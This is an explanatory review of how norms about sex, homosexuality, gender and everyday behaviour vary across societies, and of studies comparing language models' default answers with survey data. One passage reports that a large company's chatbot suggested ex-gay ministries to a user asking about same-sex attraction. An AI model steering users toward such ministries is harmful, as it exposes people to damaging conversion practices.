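# Cultural variation in norms about gender, sexuality and nature, and the defaults of language models

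## How norms are measured and what a cultural default is

A social norm is a judgement, shared within a society, about which behaviour is acceptable. Norms about sex, marriage, women's work, gender and the treatment of the natural world differ greatly between societies, and social scientists have recorded these differences for decades. The differences now matter in practice for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the models learn largely from English text and people almost everywhere ask them for advice. If someone asks whether to move in with a partner before the wedding and mentions no country, the model's answer rests on some assumption about what is normal. A model's cultural default is the set of values or assumptions it shows when the user names no culture.

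### Norms, attitudes and laws

Sex between unmarried adults is a convenient example because pollsters have asked about it in dozens of countries. For *What's morally acceptable?*, Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries whether they considered it morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Each reply records a personal attitude, which is what one person thinks of the behaviour. The answers varied widely by country, with 97% of Indonesians and 91% of Turks calling such sex unacceptable, compared with 6% of Germans. Pew returned to moral questions in 25 countries in 2025, for *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026).

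A perceived norm is what people believe most others in their society think, and it can be very wrong. In *Perils of Perception* (2016), the polling company Ipsos asked people to guess what share of their compatriots had called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable. The average Dutch guess was 34%, but the surveyed figure was 5%. Indonesians guessed 79% and Turks 72%, both well below the surveyed figures. Some of this error is arithmetic, since almost any wrong guess about a figure of 5% will be too high and almost any wrong guess about 97% too low. Some of it may also reflect who was asked. Ipsos used online panels in most countries, and its summary attributes an odd Indian answer about home ownership to the urban, middle-class people such panels reach. Indonesians from a similar background may be guessing quite accurately about the people they know.

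The norm itself is harder to observe than either of these. Economists who study norms often define them by the social rewards and punishments that encourage a behaviour. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) starts from that definition but uses a simpler measure. The researchers asked 66,214 people in 60 countries whether they agreed with one of two statements, for instance that women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and treated the share who agreed as the actual norm. They then asked how many of 100 random men, and of 100 random women, in the country would agree, and treated the answers as the perceived norm. Nearly all survey research likewise adds up attitudes and calls the total a norm. This is a reasonable shortcut, but we can't tell from a figure of 97% disapproval whether an unmarried couple can expect gossip, a family quarrel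 or something worse. A norm also does not always weaken when attitudes do. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people in every country underestimated how many others supported women's freedom to work, and a person who privately approves but expects the neighbours to object may well behave as if the old norm still held.

Law is also separate from norms, so a model asked about one doesn't answer the question by describing the other. Turkey has no law against sex between unmarried adults, despite the 91%. Indonesia's new criminal code, in force since January 2026, makes sex outside marriage punishable by up to a year in prison, though only a spouse, parent or child can file the complaint. Rules also vary within Indonesia. In Banda Aceh, the capital of a province that enforces Islamic criminal law, a couple received 21 strokes each for kissing in a livestream, as the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал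 reported in *Покарання за поцілунок* (2026).

### What surveys catch and what they miss

Most knowledge of how norms vary between countries comes from surveys that ask a sample of people in each country the same questions. Researchers usually measure language models against the World Values Survey (WVS), which has surveyed over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. In each country, a local team uses a common questionnaire translated into the local language and surveys a sample that must represent at least 95% of the population, according to WVS Indonesia. The standard method is an interview in the respondent's home.

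Practice is less uniform than the rules. In South Korea, the World Values Survey aimed for a sample of 1,200 adults and left out Jeju Island, an omission that hardly affects the results because the island has under 1% of the population. In New Zealand, the survey went out by post, and according to the survey's notes on that round, the organisers expected older people to be overrepresented among the replies. A model found to be "close to New Zealand" therefore gives answers close to those of the New Zealanders who replied, who may differ from the population as a whole.

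Translation is a bigger worry. Bursztyn and colleagues needed versions for 108 combinations of country and language, and had each one translated back into English and checked by native speakers. Even when the translation is faithful, the language of an interview can shift the answers by bringing a different cultural frame to mind. *Implicit bias in digital health* compares this effect with what happens when users prompt a model in different languages.

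Social desirability bias, the tendency to give the respectable answer, can also distort survey results. An unmarried Indonesian who hears a stranger ask about premarital sex, with family in the next room, has good reason to express disapproval. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this bias in several ways. Direct and indirect questions produced nearly the same answers, and the interviewer's gender made no difference. These results are reassuring for questions about women's work, but we can't assume the same for questions about sex. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) points out that survey teams in some countries leave out taboo questions altogether, and so the data are likely to be scarcest where disapproval is strongest.

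Researchers who cannot afford a national sample often recruit students. Students in Jakarta are younger, more urban and better educated than Indonesians as a whole, and they probably have more in common with students in Berlin than their parents have with each other, so comparing student samples tends to understate the differences between countries. An older problem is generalising about all people from a narrow group. In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that their discipline had based its claims about human beings on an unusual minority, which they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Research on language models now uses the term for the populations whose values the models' answers most resemble.

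### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the hundreds of questions in the World Values Survey (WVS) to a map with two axes. They used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together across countries and replaces each group with a single score. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and tracks how much religious doctrine matters in a society (World Values Survey, *WVS Cultural Map*, 2023). The second runs from survival to self-expression values. In societies that score high on it, individuals tend to plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

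Inglehart found in 1997 that the two axes accounted for over half of the variation between countries in more than twenty measures of basic values, and the same axes emerged from a later round of surveys that added 23 countries, according to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011). The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* reports that ten questions, five for each axis, are enough to reproduce them.

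Two of the ten questions ask whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. A country's place on the map therefore depends partly on its sexual norms, so using its place to explain those norms would be circular. Countries tend to drift towards the secular, self-expressive corner as they grow richer and better educated, and the World Values Survey describes this as "emancipatory moral progression". The drift is a finding, but calling it progress is a moral opinion that many people in the opposite corner would reject.

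A country's point on the map is also an average, so it doesn't show variation within the country, such as devout Swedes or secular Jordanians. The map treats each country as if it were a culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* does the same, though it calls this "a gross simplification".

### Ethnographic codings

National surveys provide little data on small societies and none on those that existed before polling. Researchers study these societies through ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists, missionaries and travellers wrote after living among a people. George Murdock and Douglas White made such accounts comparable in 1969 with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which covers 186 societies, most of them pre-industrial, each at a particular place and date. They spread their choices widely because neighbouring peoples borrow customs from each other, and a borrowed custom is not independent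 evidence. Coders read the sources on each society and convert the descriptions into numerical codes. In 1976 Gwen Broude and Sarah Greene published such codes for sexual attitudes and practices, including a scale of how strongly each society approved or disapproved of premarital sex.

Coded ethnographies show a far wider range of norms than surveys of modern states can, but the entry for a whole people often relies on one observer. Margaret Mead described adolescent sex in Samoa in 1928 as relaxed and largely free of guilt. Derek Freeman, who also did fieldwork there, argued in 1983 that Samoans prized virginity and guarded it. A coder who had read only Mead would have scored Samoa differently from one who had read only Freeman. The codes also describe a society only as it was when the observer visited, and a blank may mean only that the observer never asked.

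Studies of language models seldom use these codings. In practice, researchers check models against the societies that have a polling industry.

### Three questions about a model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and so picks up grammar, facts and many assumptions. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings from people or other models to teach it to follow instructions, prefer some answers and refuse others. A default could come from either stage, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* calls it unclear which is responsible.

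Studies of culture in language models tend to conflate three questions: what a model answers when nobody names a culture, how accurately it can describe a named culture, and whether its answers change the people who use it. For the unmarried couple discussed earlier, the first question is what advice they get if they don't say where they live. The second is how accurately the model can report what Indonesians think of couples like them. The third is whether Indonesians who consult the model for a year come to think differently.

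*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) shows how the first two can differ. The team generated 9,261 situations from 75 countries, using the country profiles of the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host is expected to set aside and open later. When the prompt did not name a country, advice from the model Gemma-3-12B matched the documented custom in 40.4% of cases. Telling the model where the scene took place, known as country prompting, raised the figure to 63.2%. Gemma's default advice therefore did not reflect all the knowledge it had of local customs.

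Advice to open a present at once isn't a mistake when nobody has mentioned Indonesia, but it matters that models' unstated assumptions so often favor the same few countries. When no country was named, the three models in the study matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

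A model can also know a norm and not use it. When Arif and colleagues named the country in the prompt but added a false statement about its custom, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, Gemma's rate fell to 16.2%. On a smaller set of cases, they then blocked the model's internal access to the false sentence. The rate rose back to 66.5%, about the same as when the prompt never contained the sentence, so the model had the right answer available but had followed the prompt.

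Results also depend on how the question is asked. With the country named, Gemma picked the right custom from two options 83.7% of the time, about 20 points higher than when it wrote advice freely. Multiple-choice tests, which most of this research relies on, can therefore overstate how well a model does in open-ended writing. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models and measured the distance between each model's answer and the spread of human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. (The distance can hardly reach 0, because the model's single answer is compared with a population's many answers.) Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a given country reduced the distance only slightly, from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270.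 Local-language prompting, in which the question is in a language of the society concerned and no country is named, did not help GPT-5.4 at all. The gap between stating the user's country and asking for a prediction is common but not universal, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference between the two.

Wedgwood and colleagues leave open the moral question of whether GPT-5.4 *should* shift its own answers for an Egyptian user. The model's predictions show that it is fairly knowledgeable, but the answers it gives users shift little, so a study that tests only one of these will miss the other finding.

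A model's measured default depends on the instrument. Arif and colleagues examined models' internal states and found that a model given no country behaves as if it had been told the United States. *LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 survey questions to ten models and found their answers closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the Inglehart-Welzel map. That prompt tests the model's knowledge of humanity, and most people live in countries far from that zone on the map. The three results all point to rich, mostly Western countries but agree on little more specific than that.

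Language models tend to make societies look more alike than they are in surveys, even when the prompt names the country. This is called compression. Abels and colleagues found that answers for a named country moved toward that country's real position on the map but didn't reach it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports compression across 90 societies.

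None of these experiments addresses the third question, whether a model changes the people who use it, because none of them included users. To answer it, researchers have to compare people who used a model with people who did not, and measure their views or writing afterwards. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites work of this kind, in which people who used a model to develop ideas produced ideas more like one another's. A strong default could shift users' views or writing in the same direction, but a biased model would change nothing if users ignored it, and a well-informed model could still make its users more alike.

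## Moral judgement of homosexuality in surveys and in model answers

Countries differ more widely on the morality of homosexuality than on most other moral questions. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 96% of Nigerians and 93% of Indonesians called it morally unacceptable, compared with 39% of Americans and 5% of both Germans and Swedes. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, along with answers about eight other behaviours. Countries agreed much more on some of these. For example, at least half of adults in every country disapproved of extramarital affairs.

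### Opinion in 25 countries

Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries, conducted between January and May 2025. The median shares across countries were 38% for homosexuality being "acceptable", 30% for "not a moral issue" and 28% for "unacceptable". Americans were more likely to say that homosexuality was not a moral issue (37%) than that it was acceptable (23%). The World Values Survey (WVS) doesn't offer the "not a moral issue" option. It asks how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, so even someone who thinks the question is misplaced has to pick a number.

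Interviewers phoned respondents in most of the richer countries and met them face to face in ten others, including Nigeria and Indonesia. Nigeria imprisons people for gay sex, so disapproval is the safer answer to give an interviewer in person, and the 96% may somewhat overstate private disapproval. But concealment could not plausibly explain the whole 91-point gap.

Disapproval of homosexuality fell in several of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed in both 2013 and 2025. In the United States, support for same-sex marriage rose from 35% in 2001 to 63% in 2023, while opposition fell from 57% to 34%.

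Views also differ widely between groups within a country. In Greece, 40% of men call homosexuality wrong but only 20% of women do, and in the United Kingdom the figures are 20% and 11%. Among Americans, 59% of Protestants disapprove, compared with 34% of Catholics. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in most countries where they could compare the two groups, and in Argentina Protestants were at least twice as likely as Catholics to disapprove. So a model that matches the American average may still be a poor match for the views of a particular American.

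### Criminal law and marriage law

Laws vary about as much as opinions and have recently changed in both directions. ILGA World's *Pride Month* (2026) counts 65 member states of the United Nations, about a third, that criminalised consensual same-sex acts in May 2026. The number had grown in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade. Niger adopted a ban in June 2026. In November the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from several former British colonies, struck down the ban in Trinidad and Tobago. *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* (Stewart, 2026) also counts 65 after both changes.

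Any such total depends on what counts as a national ban. Stewart includes Indonesia, where only certain regions have a law against gay sex.

At the other end of the range, 39 countries allow same-sex couples to marry. Human Progress' *1.5 billion people now live in countries with legal gay marriage* (2026) takes this figure from Our World in Data, and Equaldex's *Same-sex marriage* gives the same one. About one person in five lives in these countries. Some cases are borderline here too. Pew Research Center lists Nepal among the countries that legalised same-sex marriage in 2024, but *Nepal Supreme Court rules in favour of same-sex marriage* (Sugg, 2026) reports that the court still had to order the government to ensure marriage equality in June 2026. Bolivia had its first civil marriage between two women in August 2026, although same-sex couples there have no nationwide guarantee that they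 can marry, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bolivia’s First Same-Sex Marriage Is a Historic Step Forward* (2026).

### Claude and 90 national averages

Someone who asks a chatbot about a gay relative may live under any of these laws and may not mention which. One way to find a model's defaults in that situation is to give it the survey. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave it to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The constitution in the title is a list of principles that Anthropic used in training and has since replaced with a longer document.

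Pourdavood selected 55 WVS questions, favouring those on which national averages differ most, so the results shouldn't be extended to questions on which most of the world agrees. Pourdavood asked Claude each question five times and told it to choose the option that best represented its view. On homosexuality, Claude answered 10, "always justifiable", every time.

Pourdavood correlated Claude's answers with the average answers of each of 90 countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly from question to question. Germany came first at 0.86, followed by the Netherlands at 0.85 and New Zealand at 0.84. The United States came 14th at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya came last, both below 0.3. The order at the top is uncertain because the comparison rests on only 52 usable answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 0.92 for Germany and from 0.63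 to 0.86 for the United States, so Claude may not be closer to German opinion than to American, though it is clearly closer to both than to Pakistani opinion.

A correlation also ignores the level of the answers. If Claude rated every question exactly one point above the German average, its correlation with Germany would be perfect. Claude's answers can therefore correlate strongly with Germany's and still fall outside the range of national averages, as they did on 31 of the 47 questions for which Pourdavood had enough repeated answers. On homosexuality, the national averages run from 1.12 to 9.02, and Claude answered 10. Its answer on same-sex couples as parents was also more favourable than any country's average.

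### Whether the answers are "beyond human"

Pourdavood calls this pattern "beyond-human extremity". The calculation is sound, but the phrase is misleading because the comparison is between a single respondent and national averages. A national average can reach 10 only if everyone in the sample answers 10, so the many people who choose the end of the scale are beyond every national average.

In the most permissive country, the average answer is 9.02. If 5% of its people answered 1, an assumption based on the 5% in Germany and Sweden who call homosexuality unacceptable, the other 95% must have averaged 9.44. Since answers are whole numbers no higher than 10, at least 42% of the population must then have answered 10. Without the assumption about the 5%, the average alone allows any share from 2% to 89%. But Claude's answer is plainly an ordinary one in a country like this.

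The same reasoning applies to the strictest country, where the average is 1.12. At least 88% of respondents there must have answered 1, which is below the lowest national average. By the test that makes Claude "beyond human", most people in that country are also "beyond human". The average does show how unusual Claude's view would be there, since at most 1.3% of respondents can have answered 10.

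Pourdavood acknowledges that answers at the end of the scale may make Claude look more extreme than it is. Of the ten questions the paper uses to illustrate the pattern, Claude answered nine at the end of the scale. The exception is income equality, where Claude answered 2 and the lowest national average was 4.37, a gap that the end of the scale can't explain. When Pourdavood combined answers into a score for the self-expression axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, Claude scored 1.881, slightly above Denmark's 1.869, the highest of the 90 countries.

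A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Plenty of people would answer 10 on homosexuality, but fewer would also accept drug addicts as neighbours, reject the death penalty completely and take the most liberal option on nearly every other moral question. National averages can't show whether anyone answers this way, so a researcher would have to count the individual questionnaires with answers as uniform as Claude's.

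I'd expect such people to exist, but a user's situation would differ from theirs even so.

A Dane with permissive views lives among people who hold other opinions, but everyone who consults the same model gets much the same answer. Claude gave the same answer in every run on 40 of the 47 questions.

### Advice to a parent whose son has come out

Because people rarely ask a chatbot to rate homosexuality out of ten, Pourdavood also rewrote each survey question as a request for advice. In the request about homosexuality, the user comes from a traditional family and has a 19-year-old son who has just come out as gay. The user's parents want the son to be told that this is wrong, while the user's wife wants to support him fully. Claude received each request once without a country and then with an opening sentence that placed the user in one of twelve countries, including Sweden, Bangladesh, Nigeria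 and Egypt. Another instance of Claude read the replies and rated the view they implied on the original survey scale. A human coder checked 40 of the replies, and the coder's ratings never differed from Claude's by more than one point.

Naming the country made almost no difference. The average shift ranged from -0.17 standard deviations for Bangladesh to 0.09 for France, and researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as the threshold for a small effect. The score did not change in three quarters of the comparisons with survey data. When it did change, it moved towards the named country's average 60% of the time. Claude usually presented several views and leaned towards one of them, and it deferred to the user's culture or values in only 3.5% of replies.

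These figures average over all 55 topics and measure only the moral position a reply implies. Suppose Claude told a Swedish parent to support the son, and told an Egyptian parent to support him but keep the matter private because the police prosecute gay men. Both replies could receive the same score, although the second takes much more account of where the family lives. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that Claude's moral position stays the same across countries than it is for Pourdavood's broader conclusion that the advice is uniform in substance.

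It is hard for a model to answer without taking some moral position. When a question has no universal right answer, Claude's reply "inevitably reflects certain values", according to Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*.

The advice also looks less extreme than the survey answers. The coding model never scored a reply above 9 on a ten-point scale, so even the most accepting advice about the son would fall just inside the range of national averages. This may be because the coding model tends not to use the ends of the scale, as Pourdavood suggests, but it is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 10.

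### Other models and other languages

Claude's resemblance to north-western Europe fits an earlier finding about GPT. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues gave five versions of GPT the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, including the one on homosexuality. According to Pourdavood's summary, all five gave answers like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the models to respond as a person from a named country brought their answers closer to the survey data for 71% to 81% of countries. This is compatible with the near-zero effect in Claude's advice, because Tao and colleagues asked the models to imitate someone else, while Pourdavood only said where the user was. Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of prompt in GPT-5.4.

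In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) extended the comparison to eight models, 66 countries and 144 questions on many subjects. They asked each model to give a percentage for every answer option, which avoids comparing a single answer with a whole population. They then scored how closely these percentages matched each country's actual percentages, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did not match China especially well. It scored highest for countries such as the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89) and lowest for Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79).

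The high score for Chile is less informative than it seems, because Chilean opinion is close to the average of all the countries and any middling set of answers will match it. Liu and colleagues therefore used the match between that global average and each country as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the baseline did and some rich countries better, but it did worse than the baseline for most countries, including Chile.

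Asking in the local language improved scores in over 82% of this study's 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across the eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person produced almost the same gain. Wedgwood and colleagues, however, found no benefit from using the local language with GPT-5.4. The eight languages included Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese but not Arabic, Indonesian or Hausa, so the study left out many of the places where disapproval of homosexuality is strongest.

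Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked one OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, how justifiable various acts are, using the languages in which the WVS and its European counterpart had interviewed people. They used the answers to build a moral profile for each country and measured the distances between countries. The model's answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between populations. WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world than in the surveys, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

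On the group of questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. This compression again appeared, even though the prompts changed only the language. It is less clear whether the model was more permissive than people outside the WEIRD countries. Vicario and colleagues take negative differences to mean that the model was stricter on this group of questions, but more lenient on the death penalty, suicide and prostitution. These readings can't both be right if the differences were calculated in the same way, so the finding that distances shrank is safer than any claim about whether the model was stricter or more lenient.

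### Whether survey answers from a model are reliable

All of this work assumes that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something stable. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) give good reasons to doubt this assumption. They used the same ten questions as Tao and colleagues and told five models to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. They then reversed the scales, so that on the abortion question, for example, 10 meant "never justifiable" instead of "always justifiable". A person who read the question carefully would change the number to express the same opinion.

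The models often failed to give equivalent answers when the scales were reversed. With the original scales, GPT-4o's answers for the man from Dhaka matched the Bangladeshi survey data on eight of the ten questions, but with the reversed scales they matched on only four. As the man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10, but after the reversal its answer was equivalent to 3 on the original scale. Letting the models answer in their own words usually improved the match with the survey data, though Bangladesh was a partial exception. By contrast, Arif and colleagues found that Gemma did better on multiple choice when the questions were about everyday customs.

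The main reply is that individual answers can be unstable while the overall pattern holds. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and found that each model's scores across countries before and after shuffling had a correlation of at least 0.966, so each model still matched largely the same countries well. The two results are compatible because a single changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points when there are ten questions, whereas errors partly cancel out over 144 questions. Reversing the meaning of the numbers is also a harder test than reordering a list.

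A claim about one question therefore needs more support than a claim about a whole profile. Claude's score of 10 on homosexuality has some support, because Pourdavood found that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave answers at the end of the scale on the same questions. Removing the instruction to express a view raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusals from 15% to 44% of responses, but the answers it still gave hardly changed. However, repeating the same wording five times can't reveal a problem with that wording, and Pourdavood did not reverse the scales.

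### Stated views and the couples a model depicts

A model could rate homosexuality as always justifiable and still represent every couple as a man and a woman. *AI is making the world straighter* (Ball, 2026) describes a small test of how ChatGPT depicts couples in images. *Gay Times* asked it ten times for a photorealistic picture of a happy couple on holiday, kissing while taking a selfie, and cleared its memory between attempts. All ten couples appeared to be heterosexual.

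Ten pictures are too few to show that ChatGPT underrepresents same-sex couples. Same-sex couples made up 1.3% of the married couples heading American households in 2023, according to Pew Research Center. If ChatGPT depicted them at that rate, ten pictures would include none about 88% of the time. Even at a rate of one in ten, ten pictures would include none about a third of the time.

More tellingly, the man stood on the left in all ten pictures and always held the camera. If he were equally likely to stand on either side, he would be on the left in all ten about once in a thousand tries. This suggests that the model was repeating one stereotyped image of a couple instead of drawing on the variety of real ones. A model that always depicts the most typical couple will never depict a same-sex one, however permissive its survey answers are.

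What models write in conversation can also depart from permissive survey answers. Ball reports that the American advocacy organisation GLAAD found a large technology company's chatbot suggesting ex-gay ministries, as late as April 2025, when asked for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". The article does not name the chatbot, so this isn't evidence that a single model gives permissive survey answers and then contradicts them in conversation.

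A better test would be to ask a model the survey question and also request a thousand short stories about a couple, giving no other details. If same-sex couples were as common in the stories as they are among married American couples, about 13 of the stories would feature one.

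## Kissing, flirting and other everyday behaviour in 90 societies

Most norms concern smaller matters than homosexuality or marriage law, such as whether a couple can kiss goodbye on a bus or whether people argue openly at work. These rules are unwritten, and the World Values Survey doesn't cover them. A chatbot is an obvious place to get advice on them, and since 2025 researchers have had a large survey to check its answers against.

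### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the researchers asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate different behaviours are in different situations. They combined 15 behaviours, including talking, eating, cursing, flirting and kissing on the mouth, with 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party, to make 150 scenarios. Each participant rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). They took the average rating of each scenario in a society, typically from about 54 people, as that society's norm.

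Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Lead researcher Kimmo Eriksson points out in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) that people everywhere think it wrong to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but fine while walking down the street. A language model that had learned only the world average for each scenario would therefore predict most societies' ratings fairly well, which makes the survey a tricky test of whether a model has learned how societies differ.

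The differences between societies are related to how far each one puts the protection of individuals above loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers measured this with dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from -1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each extra point went with an average rating 0.28 higher, so the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to about 0.9 points on a scale that spans five points. Societies with high scores were especially tolerant of behaviour people consider vulgar but stricter about behaviour that bothers others.

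When the researchers asked what a person who disapproved of a behaviour would object to, kissing, flirting and cursing drew the largest shares of "vulgar" answers. The place where a behaviour happened hardly affected how vulgar it seemed. Only 9% of the variation in perceived vulgarity depended on anything other than the behaviour itself, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* also compares the new ratings with a survey that the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues ran between 2000 and 2003. Across 22 societies, the average rating for flirting fell by 0.34 points, and it rose in only four. The average rating for kissing fell by just 0.07, but the change varied between societies, with a standard deviation of 0.37, and eight became more permissive. The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant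 of vulgar behaviour. They suggest that people now worry more about offending others, even if they privately disapprove less. Two of the ten situations are a workplace and a job interview, so changing views of sexual harassment may also explain part of the fall for flirting.

Ethics rules prevented researchers from asking about kissing in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and about flirting in Kuwait. If people there are as strict about public affection as one would guess, the survey understates how widely norms vary.

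The samples are a larger limitation, since students made up 70% of the average society's sample and the average age was 28. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* states that behaviour people reject in rural Bangladesh is typically also unacceptable in urban Australia, but a sample like this can't reveal much about rural Bangladesh. Respondents' answers about belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice do put countries in much the same order as nationally representative surveys, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. The survey is therefore good evidence of which societies are stricter than others, but weaker evidence of how much stricter, because student samples tend to understate such differences.

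### Whether couples kiss everywhere

Couples apparently do not kiss in many recorded cultures, although a survey question about kissing on a bus presupposes that they do. Jankowiak, Volsche and Garcia (2015), in *Is the Romantic–Sexual Kiss a Near Human Universal?*, looked for lip-to-lip kissing between lovers in 168 cultures and found it in 46%. They used two ethnographic collections (one of them the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample) and a survey of ethnographers.

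Romantic kissing was more common in societies with distinct social classes and rare among egalitarian foragers. Sapiens' *The Half of the World That Doesn't Make Out* describes an exception in the Arctic, where nine of eleven foraging societies kissed romantically. The researchers speculate that the face is the obvious part of the body to touch when thick furs cover everything else. Some peoples were disgusted when they first encountered kissing, as the Thonga of southern Africa were when they saw Europeans kiss in 1890.

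In a report by WGBH (2015), the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar doubted the figure of 46%. He argued that ethnographers could record kissing only if they saw it or heard about it, and that most had no interest in the subject. Jankowiak replied that the team had also interviewed living ethnographers, some of whom had asked about kissing directly. One ethnographer's informants said they nibbled each other's eyebrows during sex but thought kissing was disgusting. The team also looked for accounts that mention parents kissing children but not couples kissing, since an author who noticed parents kissing children would probably have noticed couples kissing too.

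These replies support the claim that romantic kissing is not universal, which needs only a few well-documented exceptions, but they don't support the 46% figure. The team's dataset listed Serbs, Montenegrins and Albanians as "unknown", and the paper counted all three as having no romantic kissing, although it recorded the practice among neighbouring Croats and Bosnians. The true share of cultures with romantic kissing is probably higher than 46%. The figure also counts cultures, many of them tiny, rather than people, and most people alive today belong to large, stratified societies of the kind where romantic kissing is common.

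Among countries where couples kiss, the frequency varies. *National income inequality predicts cultural variation in mouth to mouth kissing* reports that across 13 countries, people in more unequal ones kissed their partners more often (a correlation of 0.67), but found no such link for hugging or sex. These findings don't show what people think of kissing in public, since couples who kiss at home may still strongly disapprove of it there.

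### Size and pattern are separate errors

Eriksson and two other members of the survey team then tested how accurately language models could estimate these norms, in the 2026 study introduced in the first section. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the name of a society and a scenario, and told them to estimate the average rating that people there would give. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. The study did not test what advice the models would offer.

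For each scenario, they compared the size and pattern of the differences between societies in a model's estimates with those in the survey. To compare size, they divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies, which measures how spread out the estimates are, by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means that the estimates vary as much across societies as the survey averages do, and a ratio below 1 means that the model compresses the differences. To compare the pattern, meaning which societies are stricter and which more lenient, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages.

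A model can underestimate how much societies differ and still get their order and relative distances right. Suppose three societies have survey averages of -1, 0 and 1 for kissing in a park. Model A estimates -0.4, 0 and 0.4, and model B estimates -0.4, 0.4 and 0. Both have a spread ratio of 0.4, but A's correlation with the survey is 1, while B's is 0.5 because it swaps the second and third societies. Multiplying the estimates by 2.5 would correct the spread of both models and make A's estimates exact, but B would still have those two societies swapped.

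The real models made both errors:

| Model | Spread ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column covers the easier task of comparing the 150 scenarios within one society, such as rating laughing as more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, and the models did this well. The two middle columns are averages over scenarios, and their values are poor. Random error in the survey explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues estimate spread ratios of 0.47 to 0.54 and correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. If student samples do understate the differences between countries, the models compress the differences between whole populations even more than these figures suggest.

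The models underestimated the differences between countries, but a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings can't be the cause. Within a society, their ratings were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as the survey's, so they exaggerated the differences between settings such as a funeral and a party.

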